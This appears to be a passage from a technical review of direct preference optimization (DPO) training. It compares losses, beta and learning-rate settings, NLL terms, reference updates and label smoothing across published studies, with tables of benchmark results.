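The two pushes on the termination tokens would cancel if the network treated the ends of both responses alike, but in practice some push is left over. This could make answers too short if it favours stopping, or make the model ramble or repeat itself if it doesn't. Masking leaves the termination tokens out of both log-ratios, so the loss no longer pushes on them directly. The TeleChat report gives more stable training as the reason for masking.

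Masking the termination token should apply only to the loss. The trained policy still generates that token when it stops, and the token's probability can change because training on other tokens updates the same network. A KL measurement that leaves out the termination token would miss this change.

The TeleChat developers also added an NLL term with a weight of 0.2. They call it crucial for performance and cite Pang and colleagues, whose evidence came from reasoning tasks. With a beta of 0.1 and a 300-token response, the term's weight on the chosen response at the start of training would be four times DPO's if the term is summed over tokens, and about 1/75 of DPO's if it is averaged.

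### From fixed pairs to new responses in Apertus 1.5

Xu and colleagues first tried to train both sizes of Apertus 1.5 with online DPO alone. This worked for the 8B model but made the 70B model's answers short and brittle, so they trained the larger model on fixed pairs first.

For the fixed dataset, 24 models with 0.5B to 675B parameters answered the prompts, and a 235B judge scored the answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Removing benchmark questions and long responses left about 246,000 pairs.

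In the online stage, the current policy generated 8 or 12 responses to each prompt, a smaller judge scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst formed a pair. With so few samples, this rule selects a much less extreme rejected response than it would with many, because the worst of 8 or 12 normally distributed scores is on average only 1.4 or 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. The rule therefore need not conflict with *Finding the Sweet Spot*, which favoured a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean over the lowest-scoring of 200.

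Preference training raised the average score on the developers' benchmark suite from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model. Mathematics and safety scores also rose at both sizes. The share of degenerate outputs from the 70B model fell from 10.6% to 3.3%. These results support the recipe as a whole but don't isolate the effect of any one setting.

If the online stage used its own starting model as the reference, as DPO usually does, a divergence budget for the 70B model would have to cover both stages.

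### Eight losses with tuned settings

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses on the same starting models and data. They tried at least six betas for each loss and usually three or four learning rates. The table shows each loss at its best settings. The TL;DR column gives the share of 500 summaries that GPT-4o preferred to the dataset's own summaries.

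| Loss | Type | TL;DR, Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

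On TL;DR, seven of the eight losses scored within 2.4 points of each other. The task may have been too easy to separate them, since a win rate above 90% leaves little room for improvement. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 2.5 points higher than DPO, but their confidence intervals overlap.

The clearest difference is between pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores, and pointwise losses, which push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both the 8B model and Mistral 7B. The 3B results were mixed.

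The first section raised the concern that DPO's loss does not change when both responses become less likely by the same factor. These four pointwise losses constrain the probability of each response in the dataset separately, but they produced worse chat models at the larger sizes. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to move all the scores for a prompt together, which leaves less for ranking difficult pairs.

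**Tuning beta changed results more than switching between most losses.** ORPO and ASFT normally have no beta, but adding one and tuning it raised ORPO's win rate on TL;DR by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, the gains were 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

DPO's best beta was 0.05 on TL;DR, and 0.01, 0.003 and 0.005 for the three models trained on UltraFeedback. Fixing beta at 0.1 in an UltraFeedback comparison would make it 10 to 33 times too large for these chat benchmarks. The best UltraFeedback values are also far below the 0.1 and 0.5 in the released recipes with standard log-ratios. Their developers used other data and cared about more than chat scores, so the larger betas are not necessarily mistakes.

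**A comparison at matched KL.** Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score against KL for the 8B model, choosing the best learning rate at each beta. Pairwise losses reached higher scores, but their confidence intervals overlapped with those of the other losses, so the plot does not establish that any loss gives better quality at a given divergence. The researchers measured KL on responses sampled at temperature 0.9 from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which distorts the estimate as the section on measurement described.

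**The tuning was not fully equal.** On the Llama 3.1 8B model, SimPO was tested at one learning rate and DPO at three. On Mistral, SimPO had extra runs to tune its target margin. DPO's best learning rate was the highest tested for the 8B model and the lowest tested for Mistral, so better values may lie outside the grid. The researchers also chose settings using the same benchmarks they reported, which favours losses with larger grids.

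### How much of a reported gain survives

The borrowed DPO baselines discussed earlier give a rough check on the size of reported gains. For Llama 3 8B, the 6-point gap between the borrowed score and the score from Yuan and colleagues' DPO run is about twice β-DPO's gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. A gain the size of β-DPO's is convincing only when the same researchers tuned the baseline as carefully as the new method.

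*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 other losses in a single codebase. The experiments trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on preference pairs for GSM8K, with five seeds per loss. These are the results for some of the controls discussed earlier.

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | +3.9 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 |
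| cDPO | 50.7% | +1.0 |
| DPO | 49.8% | |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | −4.0 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 |

Li concludes that none of the losses significantly outperformed DPO and that developers can safely use the original. The test was too weak to support such a firm conclusion. It corrected for 19 comparisons, so the threshold for significance was strict, and DPO's accuracy varied by 2.3 points between seeds. The test would have missed a true gain of 5 points more than half the time.

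A bug also made many repeated runs identical. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was exactly the same across all five seeds, so the reported variation is hard to interpret. After fixing the bug, Li retrained some models with three seeds. IPO then scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, a gap several times larger than the spread between seeds. The order reversed with the 7B model, where DPO scored 83.9% and IPO 81.4%.

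SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. SimPO drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, with a target gap of $\gamma/\beta$. Li used a $\gamma$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, which gives a target of 5 nats per token. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept $\gamma/\beta$ at 0.5 on the Llama 3.1 8B model. Li's target is ten times higher and could easily damage a small model, although SimPO was the best method at 7B in Li's experiments.

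*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a small test on writing product reviews in the style of particular users. Models trained with IPO, ORPO and two other losses did not consistently beat models trained with DPO.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) instead keeps the DPO procedure fixed and varies the dataset. A smaller mixture, selected partly by reward scores, outperformed larger individual datasets on several benchmarks. This supports the view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm.

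### What a change of settings can cost

Mahadik and colleagues measured how much beta and the learning rate matter within standard DPO. For Qwen3-4B, the best model in the grid scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning about 84.5% of direct comparisons. It scored only 176 points above the supervised model, a 73.3% win rate, so the worst settings made the model worse than no DPO at all.

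Good settings often failed to transfer. The researchers chose the best of nine settings on the Dolci preference dataset and applied it to UltraFeedback. They scored the result from 0 (the best of the nine on UltraFeedback) to 1 (the worst).

| Qwen3 size | Loss from reusing the Dolci setting on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 |
| 4B | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst on the other. The best setting for the 1.7B model was the worst for the 4B model, but training the 4B model for about 30% of the full run was enough to identify its best setting. The exact rankings are uncertain because the experiments used one seed per setting and some of the best values lay at the edge of the grid.

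Even so, the recipes above are safer as starting points for a search than as settings to copy.

### Independent tests of the supervised term

Two of these sources also test a supervised likelihood term on chat. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* reports these win rates on the original AlpacaEval:

| Model | DPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.7% | 92.2% |
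| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| OLMo 7B | 79.6% | 66.5% |

The first two differences are small, but the 13-point fall for OLMo is far larger than the noise. Earlier chat studies reported small gains instead. A supervised weight that suits one model may be much too strong for another.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found a similar effect with ORPO, which normally includes a supervised loss. Starting from the same fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model, ORPO scored 13.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with that loss and 24.1% without it, while DPO scored 23.4%. The supervised loss had at least as much weight as the preference loss in these runs, so the result is evidence against weighting it heavily but does not rule out a lower weight.

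### Controls in combination

Testing two controls together takes four runs: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. The β-DPO experiment on Pythia 2.8B used this design, and the gains from its filter and from adjusting beta were additive. However, it did not measure KL.

Pang and colleagues combined an NLL term with reference updates, but they compared their method with plain DPO only in the first round, before the reference had changed. The formulas in earlier sections imply that some controls will interfere with each other.

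**NLL term and reference updates.** A hard reference update strengthens the DPO gradient but leaves the NLL weight unchanged. In the running example, with a margin of 17 nats and a beta of 0.1, the update raises the DPO weight on a pair from 0.015 to 0.05. The smallest NLL weight that keeps the chosen response from becoming less likely also roughly triples, so a weight that was sufficient before the update may now be too small.

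**Label smoothing and reference updates.** With beta and $\varepsilon$ both set to 0.1, cDPO stops widening a margin at 22 nats, measured from the current reference. Each hard update resets the measured margin to zero, so three updates would allow a total margin of up to 88 nats from the original reference. Frequent updates therefore remove most of the limit that smoothing provides.

**NLL term and length normalization.** *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* uses both an NLL term and length normalization when training Qwen3.5-4B on tool use and writing style. If the NLL term is also an average over tokens, its initial weight on the chosen response is $2\lambda/\beta$ times that of the DPO loss, regardless of response length. This makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret than in standard DPO. But lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 0.5 makes the NLL term ten times stronger relative to the preference loss, so a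 developer should not tune $\beta$ alone.

### Breadth of the evidence for each control

The grid below lists studies that compared a control, or several values of it, across more than one model family, dataset or judge, or on tests of capability. An entry means the study ran the test, not that the control helped. Studies appear under "several judges" only if they used more than one judge for the same models. The last column gives results from groups that did not propose the method. A blank means none of the studies cited here supports an entry.

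| Control | Several model families | Several datasets | Several judges | Capability tests | Independent results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta and learning rate | Mahadik and colleagues; Gorbatovski and colleagues | Mahadik and colleagues; Gorbatovski and colleagues | Mahadik and colleagues | Mahadik and colleagues; Pollanen | Large effects in several studies, but different best values |
| Adaptive beta | β-DPO and ε-DPO papers | β-DPO and ε-DPO papers | Chai | Li, for β-DPO | Li: β-DPO below DPO, not significant |
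| Penalty on measured KL | HyPO paper | HyPO paper | | | |
| Early stopping | Rafailov and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues | | *Olmo 3* | Nguyen and colleagues: early peak on TL;DR |
| NLL term | RPO paper; *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | RPO paper | | Pang and colleagues; *Rethinking DPO* | Mixed on chat |
| Reference updates | TR-DPO paper | TR-DPO paper | | TR-DPO and sDPO papers | ε-DPO paper: larger KL than DPO |
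| Label smoothing (cDPO) | Chowdhury and colleagues; Liang and colleagues | Chowdhury and colleagues; Liang and colleagues | | Li | Usually below DPO on natural labels |
| Robust DPO | Chowdhury and colleagues; Liang and colleagues | Chowdhury and colleagues; Liang and colleagues | | | Liang and colleagues: better than DPO with 40% of labels flipped |
| IPO's fixed target | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues; Tang and colleagues | | Li | Close to DPO on chat, mixed on GSM8K |
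| Data filtering | Selective DPO paper; *Unintentional Unalignment* | Selective DPO paper | fDPO paper | Selective DPO paper | |
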